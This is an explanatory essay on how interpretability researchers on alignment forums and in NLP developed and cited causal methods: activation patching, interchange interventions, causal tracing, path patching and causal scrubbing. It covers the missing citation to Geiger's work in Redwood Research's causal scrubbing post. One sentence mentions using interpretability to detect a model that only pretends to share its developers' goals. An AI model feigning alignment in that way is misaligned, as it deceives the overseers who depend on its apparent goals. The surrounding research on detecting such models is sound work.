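# How interpretability researchers on alignment forums cite earlier work since the rediscovery of causal methods

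## Which causal methods did two communities develop separately?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Many of its experiments are causal, meaning that a researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. Between 2020 and 2022, two groups of researchers developed closely related experiments of this kind. One group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the academic field concerned with computers and human language, and borrowed its ideas from causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what. The other formed around AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Its members published much of their work on company websites and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and often did not cite the academic papers.

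Whether a forum post should have cited a paper depends on how similar their methods are. Names are a poor guide to this similarity because each group named the operations independently.

### Activations, attention heads and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The computation runs through a stack of layers, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, so the computation at the last word can depend on a name ten words back. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still study, has 144 attention heads.

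*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) defines a circuit as a sub-network that closely replicates the full model's performance on one fine-grained task. A well-known example uses induction heads to continue the sequence "ABABA". One head locates an earlier "A", another picks up the token that followed it, and the model predicts "B".

In the late 2010s, NLP researchers relied heavily on probes, small classifiers trained to read some property off a model's activations. But a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no influence on the output. Researchers therefore have to change an activation to show that it affects the output.

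### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value on another input and measures how the output changes. The procedure is short:

1. Choose two inputs, x and x', that differ in one respect, and a number Y that summarises the model's output.
2. Run the model on x' and save the activation of one component. Call the saved value M(x').
3. Run the model on x. When the computation reaches that component, overwrite its activation with M(x'), and let all later layers compute as usual.
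4. Take the Y of this patched run and subtract the Y of an ordinary run on x.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and every component of interest to map where in the network the difference between the inputs has an effect.

Researchers in causal inference had a name for the number in step 4 long before anyone patched a transformer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in a conference paper, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), building on 1992 work by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. Pearl uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, because part of the drug's effect runs through it. To isolate that part, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from every patient while giving each one as much aspirin as they would have taken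 under treatment.

In symbols, let Y(x) be the outcome under input x and M(x) the value that the mediator takes under x. Let Y(x, m) be the outcome when the input is x but someone has set the mediator to m. Then:

total effect = Y(x') − Y(x)

natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x)

The patched run in step 3 produces the term Y(x, M(x')), because the input is still x, one component has the value it would have under x', and everything downstream is computed from those two values. Step 4 subtracts Y(x). So patching one component measures its natural indirect effect for that pair of inputs, and averaging over many pairs gives the population version that Pearl defined.

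This quantity is hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated person would have taken under treatment. Much of Pearl's paper works out the assumptions under which ordinary data can stand in for the missing observation. A network doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can run it on both inputs. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, when they brought mediation analysis to language models.

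Suppose x is the prompt "The capital of France is" and x' is "The capital of Italy is". A model gives each candidate token a raw score, the logit, before it computes probabilities. Let Y be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and suppose that Y(x) = −4 and Y(x') = 5. The total effect of changing the country is then 9. Suppose we save one attention head's output on the Italian prompt and patch it into the run on the French prompt, and Y becomes −1. The head's natural indirect effect is −1 − (−4) = 3, a third of the total. "Paris" is still more likely than "Rome", but the odds in its favour have dropped from about 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Some of the information about the country evidently passes through this head, though in a nonlinear network the effects of different components need not add up to the total effect.

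Vig and colleagues studied gender bias with the same design. Their prompt was "The nurse said that", and their Y was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They reported effects as proportional changes rather than differences, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. The logit difference in the example above is the logarithm of such a ratio, and on that scale the same change is about 4.5. They then intervened on neurons and attention heads, individually and in groups. In GPT-2 small, on sentences from a test set for gender bias, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

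### Causal abstraction

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. A second line of academic work tried to answer that question.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Negation complicates this task because it reverses the direction of entailment. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". A simple algorithm can solve the task by storing the relation between the two words in a variable and reversing it if the sentences contain "not". If BERT works the same way, some activation should hold the stored relation, and moving that activation from one example to another should flip the model's answer exactly when the algorithm predicts a flip.

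They called this swap an interchange intervention. At the most promising of 36 candidate locations, they ran about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples in a set of 2,678. BERT matched the algorithm on several subsets of the examples, but the largest had only 98 members. They cited both Pearl and Vig and colleagues, and conceded that the method was "not yet formally grounded".

Causal abstraction provided the grounding in 2021, with a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful higher-level description of a detailed one. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. On the input [1, 3, 5], the simple model stores 4 as its intermediate sum and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it stores 9 and outputs 15. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation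 with the 9 from the second makes the simple model output 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also outputs 14 after the corresponding swap at the place that supposedly holds its intermediate sum, the hypothesis has passed one test.

The general condition, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out in full, is that two routes lead to the same place:

τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)]

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on the network. L[i] is the state of the network after the intervention. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. H is a causal abstraction of L if τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)] for every intervention that ω covers. This means that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating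 the intervention first and then carrying it out on the simple model.

Trained networks seldom satisfy this perfectly, so researchers also want a score. Interchange intervention accuracy, which goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021), is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. It is a harder test than ordinary accuracy. A network that adds the second and third numbers first gets every sum right, but moving its intermediate value from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives 1 + 11 = 12 instead of the 14 expected under the hypothesis.

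Mediation analysis and causal abstraction perform the same operation on the network but evaluate the result differently. Mediation analysis measures how much the output changed, while causal abstraction tests whether it changed to the value that a stated hypothesis predicts.

### The two communities and where they published

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote the fullest history of the split, date the first focused NLP studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to about 2016. The NLP interpretability community got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the subject a track at its main conference. Also in 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented interchange interventions at BlackboxNLP.

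Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles about image models that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where a successor series turned in 2021 to language models, which the NLP community was already studying. Many who followed them into the subject came through AI safety and had no background in NLP or even in machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of their research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops until the middle of 2023.

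This history was written by participants, since both authors had published in the NLP work they describe. They also sort papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and networks, which have little to do with method. Some papers fit neither group well. The clearest example is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), usually called the ROME paper after the editing technique it introduced. It became the forum-based researchers' main introduction to patching, yet one of its four authors, Yonatan Belinkov, had also been an author of the 2020 mediation paper.

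The ROME paper uses causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the method's three runs. The first is a clean run on a prompt that names a subject. The second corrupts the subject's tokens with noise. The third repeats the corrupted run but restores one activation to its clean value. If x is the corrupted prompt and x' is the clean one, the gain from restoring the activation is again the natural indirect effect. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) calls the method "essentially causal mediation analysis".

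The safety community produced two more methods later in 2022. Path patching restricts activation patching to chosen routes between components. It appeared in a paper by Wang and colleagues on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. In December, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, posted causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum. This method tests an explanation by resampling every activation that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct.

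### One operation, several names

| Date | Work | Name for the operation | What changes inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Pearl | Natural indirect effect; path-specific effect | A mediator takes the value it would have under another input, everywhere or along chosen paths only |
| 2020 | Vig and colleagues | Natural indirect effect of a neuron or attention head | An activation or attention weight takes its value from an edited prompt |
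| 2020–2021 | Geiger and colleagues | Interchange intervention | An activation takes its value from a second input, and a simple model predicts the output |
| February 2022 | Meng, Bau and colleagues | Causal tracing | One activation returns to its clean value in a run with noise |
| 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Activation patching; path patching | An activation takes its value from another prompt; in path patching, only chosen receivers get it |
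| December 2022 | Redwood Research | Resampling ablation, within causal scrubbing | Activations take values from other inputs that the explanation treats as interchangeable |

The methods in these rows are closely related, and some are identical. According to Geiger and colleagues in 2025, an activation patch is typically equivalent to an interchange intervention. There are exceptions because other authors also use "activation patching" for setting an activation to zero or to an average. Causal tracing also differs slightly, since its corrupted run uses random noise instead of a second natural sentence.

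Path patching has an older counterpart in Pearl's work. In one of his examples, a cause X affects Z and W, Z affects W and the outcome Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the route X → Z → W → Y, Pearl gives W the new value of Z, but keeps the old value of Z as the input to Y and the old value of X as the direct input to W. Path patching makes the same kind of change in a transformer by sending the altered signal only to chosen receivers. Geiger and colleagues describe it as a recursive interchange intervention, which is a swap whose inserted value comes from a run that itself contained a swap.

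Causal scrubbing matches causal abstraction less closely. Each swap is an interchange intervention between inputs that agree on some variable of the simple model. But the procedure uses the simple model only to choose those inputs and never intervenes on it, so it lacks the comparison of two interventions that defines causal abstraction.

Sources that use the same term can calculate it differently. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the patched result from the unpatched one, which reverses the sign in Pearl's definition. The survey organises the whole field around mediation analysis. Its subtitle changed from a survey of "causal interpretability" in the 2024 version to a survey of "mechanistic interpretability for NLP" in the version published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026.

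### Three meanings of "rediscovery"

As the forum-based work became better known, NLP researchers complained on social media that its authors kept reinventing or rediscovering existing tools. Such complaints can refer to three different situations:

- *Independent invention.* Someone arrives at an idea without having received it from the earlier work, either directly or through an intermediary.
- *Ignorance of earlier work.* An author does not know that the earlier work exists, however the idea reached them.
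- *Known work left uncited.* An author knows the earlier work and omits it, perhaps because it seems only loosely related, perhaps out of haste or because the norms of the venue do not ask for it.

Rediscovering a method is different from failing to cite earlier work on it. Strictly, a researcher rediscovers an idea only by arriving at it without knowing that it exists. Someone who picks up a technique from a colleague has not rediscovered it, even if they don't know where it started. Another researcher may invent a method independently, find the precedent a week before posting, and leave it out. Leaving out a paper one has read is a different problem from not knowing about it, and would need a different remedy.

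Activation patching is a weak example of rediscovery in this strict sense. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, credited the technique to the ROME paper in his popular 2022 guide to the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit two earlier papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, both from 2020, with first applying it to neural networks. This suggests that at least some forum-based researchers learned the technique from an academic paper, though not from the ones that first used it. We can't tell from Nanda's attribution whether he knew the 2020 papers at the time. Path patching and causal scrubbing are more likely to have been invented independently, since both took shape inside the safety community and causal scrubbing added a procedure of its own.

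A reference list cannot show which of these happened, because a missing citation looks the same in all three cases. Better evidence comes from what authors wrote after someone pointed them to the earlier paper, whether in a comment reply, an acknowledgement, or a correction to the original post.

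## What happened when causal scrubbing appeared without citing causal abstraction?

The missing citation to causal abstraction in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing post is probably the best documented in this field, because one of the method's authors later explained the omission in writing. Redwood posted the method on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, two years after Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford began publishing on interchange interventions. Redwood did not mention the Stanford papers in the post, although both groups tested explanations by swapping activations between inputs.

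### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) opens by complaining that interpretability researchers had mostly judged their explanations in ad hoc ways. Redwood wanted a mechanical test. A researcher would state an explanation precisely, and an algorithm would work out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation were right, swap as many of them as possible, and measure how well the network still performed.

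The researcher supplies a graph of the network's computation (L, in the notation of causal abstraction), a graph of the simple model (H), and a correspondence that matches each node of H to a node of L. The researcher may redraw L, for example by splitting one activation into two terms, as long as its outputs stay the same. Any node of L without a counterpart in H is unimportant under the hypothesis.

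The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw an input at random from the dataset. Call it the reference input.
2. Start at the network's output and look at the nodes that feed into it.
3. If one of these nodes has a counterpart in H, draw a new input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the reference input. Use the new input as the reference for this node, and treat the nodes that feed into it in the same way.
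4. If a node has no counterpart, take its activation from any random input. Unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
5. On reaching the network's inputs, stop, and compute forwards from the collected values to get an output.
6. Repeat this for many reference inputs, and compare the average result with the network's ordinary average.

Redwood illustrates the procedure with a small network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D returns "true" if either check succeeds. Node C and the third number don't matter.

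Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). D's counterpart is true, so D's activation can come from any other input that makes it true, such as (8, 0, 4). On that input, A's counterpart is true and B's is false, so A's activation can come from any input whose first number is above 3, and B's from any input whose second number is 3 or less. C's activation can come from any input. The final computation may use none of the original numbers, but the network should still answer "true" if the hypothesis is right.

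Earlier studies often tested a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood preferred to use activations from other inputs, because zeros and averages can put a network into states it never otherwise reaches. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* (2022) gives the example of a network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. This network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but uses M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the network switch to M3, so M2 looks useless. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input doesn't cause the switch, so performance drops, which correctly shows that the network uses M2.

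### What Redwood found with it

Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of the network's performance survived the swaps. Loss is a measure of how bad a network's predictions are, and the randomised loss is what the network gets when someone shuffles the correct answers. The score is:

performance recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − ordinary loss)

A hypothesis scores 100% if the swaps leave the network's performance unchanged, and 0% if they reduce it to the level of shuffled answers. Scores can also fall above 100% or below 0%.

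One test used a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. Redwood first claimed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and the other checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The second claim added that the two counting heads get their information from the first position in the string, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses. The third claim added how the remaining head uses the depth at each position.

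| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More specific hypotheses score lower because they permit more swaps. When a hypothesis makes all three claims, a single run can mix activations from up to 51 different inputs. Redwood concluded that the explanation was roughly right but either missed some routes information takes or misidentified some of the features the network uses.

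The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer language model. On text where induction is likely to help, the standard account of how these heads work recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood then revised the account so that a head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and could receive information about the current token through the first layer as well as directly. Redwood also treated three first-layer heads separately because they attend to repeats of the current token. The revised account recovered 86%.

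These scores are hard to judge. A few months later, a co-author commented under the post that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret such numbers. But the induction result showed that a popular explanation left a lot out. The later argument about credit concerned the method rather than these experiments.

### What the related-work section covered

Redwood's related-work section has three headings. Under ablation, it discusses Nanda and Lieberum's study of how a network does modular addition, Anthropic's paper on induction heads, and the paper on indirect object identification. The causal tracing heading covers the ROME paper's method, and the last covers "heuristic explanations", an approach from the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit. Of these five works, only the ROME paper came from outside the AI safety community.

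The discussion of causal tracing makes the omission of Geiger more striking. Redwood named two main differences between causal scrubbing and causal tracing. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about the whole network rather than looking for a path that contributes to a behaviour, and it takes activations from other inputs rather than corrupting them with random noise. Geiger's method already had both features, since it tested hypotheses about a network's structure with activations from other inputs.

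The omission predates the published post. A longer draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), invites readers to apply to a Redwood programme by November 8, which places it several weeks earlier. It has the same three headings and also doesn't cite Geiger. The draft says "there hasn't been much work on" how well an interpretation explains a behaviour. Redwood dropped that sentence before publication but didn't add citations to the Stanford papers.

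The published post thanks eight people by name for feedback, including the academic Jacob Steinhardt and Stephen Casper, who later criticised AI safety researchers for neglecting academic work. Either none of them mentioned the Stanford papers, or someone did and the post still didn't cite them.

The omission was easy to fix because forum authors can edit their posts at any time, but a June 2026 copy of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* has the same related-work section, with no reference to Geiger.

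### The exchanges about Geiger's work

A reader of the Redwood Research post raised the first challenge, commenting that causal scrubbing seemed "very similar" to recent work from the Stanford AI Lab and linking to that work. A brief reply called causal scrubbing "a pretty different algorithm" but said it tried to solve a related problem.

Erik Jenner, who was developing a similar method, wasn't satisfied with this. He replied that in both approaches, an explanation is a causal graph with a map from its nodes to the full network. Researchers use the explanation to predict what should happen when they replace activations with those from other inputs, then make the replacements to check. He listed four differences, but thought they were "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea".

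Jenner later revised his list of differences. Another commenter pointed out that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed some of them, and Jenner came to think that one of the others mattered more than he had realised.

| Difference in Jenner's first comment | How it stood by June 2023 |
|---|---|
| The Stanford method needs the network and the simple model to give the same kind of output | Still true, but researchers can add a final step to the network to remove the difference |
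| An early Stanford paper scored a hypothesis by the largest set of inputs on which it held perfectly, while causal scrubbing averages over inputs | The scores still differed, although the Stanford group had moved to interchange intervention accuracy |
| Stanford's swaps can change values in the simple model, while causal scrubbing makes only swaps that leave them unchanged | Still true, and more important than Jenner first thought |
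| Stanford researchers made one swap at a time, while causal scrubbing makes many at once | No longer true, since the newer Stanford work allowed several |

Jenner agreed that the two groups had somewhat different motives. Redwood hoped to eventually use explanations that no human would need to understand, such as to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The Stanford group also used interchange interventions during training, to give networks a chosen structure. Researchers can use the same test for either purpose, though the purpose affects what they do with a tested explanation.

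The subject came up again in February 2023, under a forum post by Casper about duplicated work in AI safety. A commenter quoted a passage in which Stanford AI Lab researchers list five of their papers on causal abstraction from 2020 to 2022, and asked whether causal scrubbing was another case of rediscovery. One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that they had been "quite familiar with Geiger et al's work before writing the post" and considered it "importantly different". The author conceded that "it seems like we forgot to cite it", and hoped a forthcoming paper would fix this.

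That paper does not seem to have appeared. Redwood still suggests citing the Alignment Forum post for causal scrubbing. Redwood researchers published a paper on path patching in 2023, but the lab stopped doing interpretability research within months of the causal scrubbing work, according to a later review by Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors.

According to the February reply, the authors knew the Stanford work before they wrote the post, but they didn't cite it. This is believable partly because ignorance would have been an easier excuse for the missing citation. They may not have known the work when they devised the algorithm, though, so independent invention is still possible. In their acknowledgements, they credit the researchers behind the indirect object identification paper with inspiring the algorithm, and thank Paul Christiano and Mark Xu for their ideas about heuristic arguments.

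The authors may have forgotten the citation at first, but that doesn't explain why they left the post unchanged after two public reminders. They may have expected the paper to settle the matter, and had little reason to return to the post once Redwood had moved on. Jenner, by contrast, edited his own comment to add a link to a detailed comparison of the methods. Readers of the post will therefore find Geiger's work only if they scroll through the comments.

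### How different were the methods?

In June 2023, Jenner, Zverev and colleagues examined both methods, along with Jenner's own, in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. They thanked Geiger and Lawrence Chan, the first-named author of causal scrubbing, for discussions and feedback, so someone from each side had a chance to correct them.

They found that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction used the same basic operation. What Redwood called a resampling ablation was "exactly the same idea" as an interchange intervention. The methods differ in which swaps they make and what they compare afterwards.

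#### Which swaps each method makes

In the network that adds three numbers, an interchange intervention on the input [1, 3, 5] can replace the stored sum of the first two numbers, 4, with the 9 from [4, 5, 6]. Causal scrubbing doesn't allow this swap because it would change a value in the simple model. It can only use a stored sum from an input whose first two numbers also add up to 4, such as [2, 2, 8], so the network's output for [1, 3, 5] should stay at 9.

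Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether the network ignores the distinctions that the simple model ignores, but not whether the simple model gives the right answer. Suppose someone proposed that the network adds the first two numbers and then subtracts the third. On [1, 3, 5] this model outputs −1 and the network outputs 9, so an interchange intervention would immediately show that the model is wrong. But the model would pass causal scrubbing because it permits exactly the same swaps as the correct one. Redwood Research acknowledged that the algorithm tests a weaker claim than the full hypothesis. It tests only whether matching nodes divide the inputs into the same groups.

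Jenner and colleagues give a more extreme example, an explanation that does nothing. Its simple model has a node for every node in the network, and each node just stores everything it receives. All the information matters under this hypothesis, so causal scrubbing can't swap anything. The network's performance therefore doesn't change, and the explanation gets a perfect score. The other methods in the comparison reject it.

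This explanation shows that a researcher can raise a score by claiming less, though nobody would offer it seriously. Redwood experimented with penalizing larger explanations to deal with the problem. One commenter who had worked with causal scrubbing argued that the ban on swaps that change the simple model was not fundamental to the method, and that nobody had yet written up an extension without it.

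#### Many swaps at once

In other ways causal scrubbing is the stricter test. When Redwood published it, the early Stanford papers had changed only one part of the simple model at a time, and some false explanations pass every test of that kind. Jenner and colleagues constructed an example. Their network checks five times, in the same way, whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and gives the majority answer. In the false simple model, two nodes check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one makes the full check. This model answers "yes" if at least four nodes do.

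A single swap never makes the network and the simple model give different answers, but two swaps can. For example, if the input is 7 and both "at least 5" nodes are given the values they would have on the number 1, three of the network's five checks still succeed, so the network answers "yes". The simple model now has only three of the four votes it needs, so it answers "no". Causal scrubbing also catches the error. On a dataset of 1, 7 and 18, the network normally answers "yes" a third of the time, but under causal scrubbing it does so only 11/48 of the time, or about 23%.

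By January 2023 the Stanford group also allowed several swaps at once, but causal scrubbing goes further by giving every path from input to output its own copy of the nodes along it, which Redwood calls treeification. Suppose A feeds into B and C, B also feeds into C, and both B and C feed into the output D. In the ordinary graph, D can combine activations from at most two inputs. In the tree, B has one copy that feeds into D and another that feeds into C. The first copy's activation can come from one input, the second's from another, and A's direct contribution to C from a third.

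A hypothesis can therefore fail on a combination that the Stanford method would never generate. However, the time for a causal scrubbing run can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, whereas the time for a run with ordinary interchange interventions grows in proportion to it. The commenter who had worked with causal scrubbing saw treeification mainly as a way to state more precise hypotheses, for example that one head matters only through its effect on one later head.

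#### What each method compares afterwards

Both methods check only the network's final output, so they can accept a simple model whose internal circuits are invented. If a network always gives the same answer, for example, any simple model with that constant output would pass both tests, whatever circuits it contained. Jenner and colleagues call these "hallucinated circuits". Full causal abstraction rules them out by also comparing intermediate values, but this requires an explicit translation between activations and the simple model's variables, which is harder to obtain. Because interchange intervention accuracy measures only output agreement, even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a valid causal abstraction when the simple model has several intermediate variables.

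Interchange intervention accuracy counts mismatches one input at a time, while causal scrubbing compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a network that should report whether two bits differ, but instead repeats the first bit, is wrong on half of the four possible inputs. If the hypothesis is that the network repeats the second bit, causal scrubbing can replace the first bit at random. The network is still wrong half the time, so its average error is unchanged and the false hypothesis passes. Compared input by input, however, the network and the hypothesized model agree only half the time.

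These examples support the causal scrubbing team's claim that their method was importantly different, at least in how it tests explanations, since each method can pass explanations that the other rejects. It is less clear how much this matters for real networks, because Jenner and colleagues used small constructed cases and expected the methods to give similar results in many practical ones. Jenner also considered the particular algorithms largely historical accidents and thought researchers could combine their components in other ways.

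The defence doesn't justify leaving out the citation, though, because authors write a related-work section partly to explain how their method differs from similar ones. Redwood did this for causal tracing, which is less like causal scrubbing than Geiger's method is.

### What a proper citation would have had to say

One paragraph under a fourth heading would have been enough to acknowledge the earlier work. It would have credited Geiger, Richardson and Potts with testing a simple causal model of a network in 2020 by swapping activations between inputs, and the 2021 work on causal abstraction with giving such tests a formal basis. It would also have said that "resampling ablation" is another name for an interchange intervention.

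The paragraph could then have described what Redwood added. Causal scrubbing derives its swaps automatically from the hypothesis, makes many of them in a single run, and treats different paths through the network separately. It can also explain a quantity such as the network's loss without needing a simple model that produces the same kind of output. In December 2022, Redwood could fairly have presented making many swaps at once as an advance on the early Stanford experiments.

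Citing causal abstraction would also have required Redwood to admit that causal scrubbing gives up comparing the network's behaviour with the simple model's predictions after a swap that changes both. Redwood would have had to narrow two of its claims as well. The post describes previous approaches as specific to particular applications, but causal abstraction was a general theory. The post also lists a formal notion of an interpretability hypothesis as its first contribution, although Geiger and his collaborators had already published one.

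Other researchers eventually explained how causal scrubbing relates to causal abstraction. Jenner and colleagues did so on the forum in 2023, and Geiger and colleagues did so from the academic side in 2025, when they described causal scrubbing and other methods in the language of causal abstraction.

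## What explains the gaps in forum researchers' reading and citing?

"Causal Scrubbing" doesn't cite Geiger's papers, although its writers knew about them. Other forum researchers seem not to have known that relevant papers existed. Someone who learned interpretability from a coding tutorial may never have heard of a 2020 paper from an NLP workshop, while someone who has read the paper may leave it out because no referee will ask about it.

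Most proposed causes come from two accounts by participants. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, wrote a forum post in February 2023 that criticised his own community. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote their 2024 history from an NLP perspective. Both rely largely on what the writers had seen, read and heard, and neither includes a count of how often forum-based researchers cited academic work.

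### Casper's argument about isolation

According to Casper, a small number of organisations did most of the interpretability research in AI safety, and their members were closely connected through personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. He thought they had settled on too few approaches. In 2022 he had co-written a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections dealt with circuits, and the safety community had produced a significant part of the work in only four. These numbers depend on how the survey divided up the field, and they don't measure the quality of the work. But they suggest that someone who read only safety researchers would miss most of what the survey covered.

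Casper had also often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. Some used "traditional interpretability" as a mildly dismissive label for everyone else's work. He agreed that nothing replaces research experience, but he feared that people who read little outside work would miss useful ideas, bet on the same few approaches and repeat old research under new names. He gave several examples of such renaming.

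One reader saw the problem in research on how AI systems could learn human values. Another thought that much of the forum's knowledge of causality stopped at the textbook by Pearl, the most famous author in causal inference, and didn't include what other people had since done with his ideas.

Other readers defended reinvention. One didn't think it was necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names, and recalled a running joke that some academic is always grumbling about a missing citation. Casper replied that his complaint went beyond missing citations. The separate vocabulary had confused him, and he thought the isolation had led people to duplicate work. The commenter answered that nobody can keep up with all of a large, messy literature and that starting from scratch can help a field progress. The commenter added that people often work on the same topic but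 much more rarely do exactly the same technical thing. In the commenter's view, Casper would have a stronger case if he could show that someone had claimed as new what another paper already contained, or give a real example of avoidable confusion.

Another commenter found some of the comparisons overstated. Explaining a network resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. That resemblance may be a good reason to read about program synthesis, but it doesn't mean anyone has reinvented it.

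The distinction between topic and technique is useful, but it doesn't excuse the citation gap for resampling ablation, which was the same operation as an interchange intervention. Starting fresh can have benefits, since a team that had begun from the early Stanford papers might have copied their restriction to one swap at a time. But researchers can develop an idea from scratch and still look for precedents before publishing it.

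### From image models to language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the divide a historical accident. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image models. Most interpretability research on these models used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Many researchers had begun to distrust saliency maps, and Olah wanted a name that would set circuits apart from them. Circuits were a new approach in computer vision, but NLP researchers had been linking behaviour to neurons, attention heads and layers for several years. The Circuits researchers still kept their name when they turned to language models.

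Many newcomers arrived through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a mentoring programme that became an important way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Someone who switched fields and worked with a safety researcher might not have met anyone who remembered the 2020 papers, whereas a doctoral student in NLP would probably have had a supervisor who did.

This explanation is plausible, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's history can't test it because of how they classify papers. They assign a paper to mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the related alignment community, and to NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the ACL. That makes sense in a history of two cultures, but defining the groups by their social networks guarantees that those networks will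 look separate. To test whether entering from outside NLP leads to missing citations, a study would select papers by method, then compare the reference lists of authors with different backgrounds.

Their evidence of neglect includes social media posts by six researchers. Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on both the 2020 mediation paper and the ROME paper, made the most specific complaint. He wrote in 2023 that one paper on interpreting and controlling language models had ignored about five years of research on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi said only that the ability under discussion was "likely not new".

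These posts show that well-informed people were annoyed, sometimes with good reason. They don't show how often forum-based researchers missed relevant work, because people complain about missing references but rarely mention when a reference list is complete. Belinkov was also criticising a research paper rather than a forum post, so the paper format evidently didn't solve the problem.

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP researchers, in turn, were unaware of the community growing on the forums, and that forum members may have taken their absence for lack of interest. This may help explain why few NLP researchers pointed out the precedents sooner. It doesn't excuse the forum researchers' missing citations, because Vig, Geiger and their colleagues published in 2020, before there was any forum work on patching language models that they could have cited.

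### Referees, venues and secrecy

A forum author can publish without a referee asking about earlier work. Readers can ask in the comments, as they did under the causal scrubbing post, but no editor can require the author to answer before publishing.

Peer review helps close these gaps only if the referees know the relevant literature. When forum-based researchers began submitting to academic conferences, they mostly chose general machine learning conferences over the NLP venues where others were publishing similar research. A referee from BlackboxNLP would have been more likely than a computer vision researcher to recognise an interchange intervention under another name. Saphra and Wiegreffe name the ACL's former preprint policy as one deterrent to submitting to NLP venues. Belinkov publicly invited the newcomers to submit there, partly because he thought shared venues would help the field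 even where people disagreed about methods.

Publishing in separate venues also kept the vocabularies different, which made earlier work harder to find even for researchers who looked for it. A search for "resampling ablation" might not turn up a paper about interchange interventions, and a search for "path patching" might miss Pearl's work on path-specific effects.

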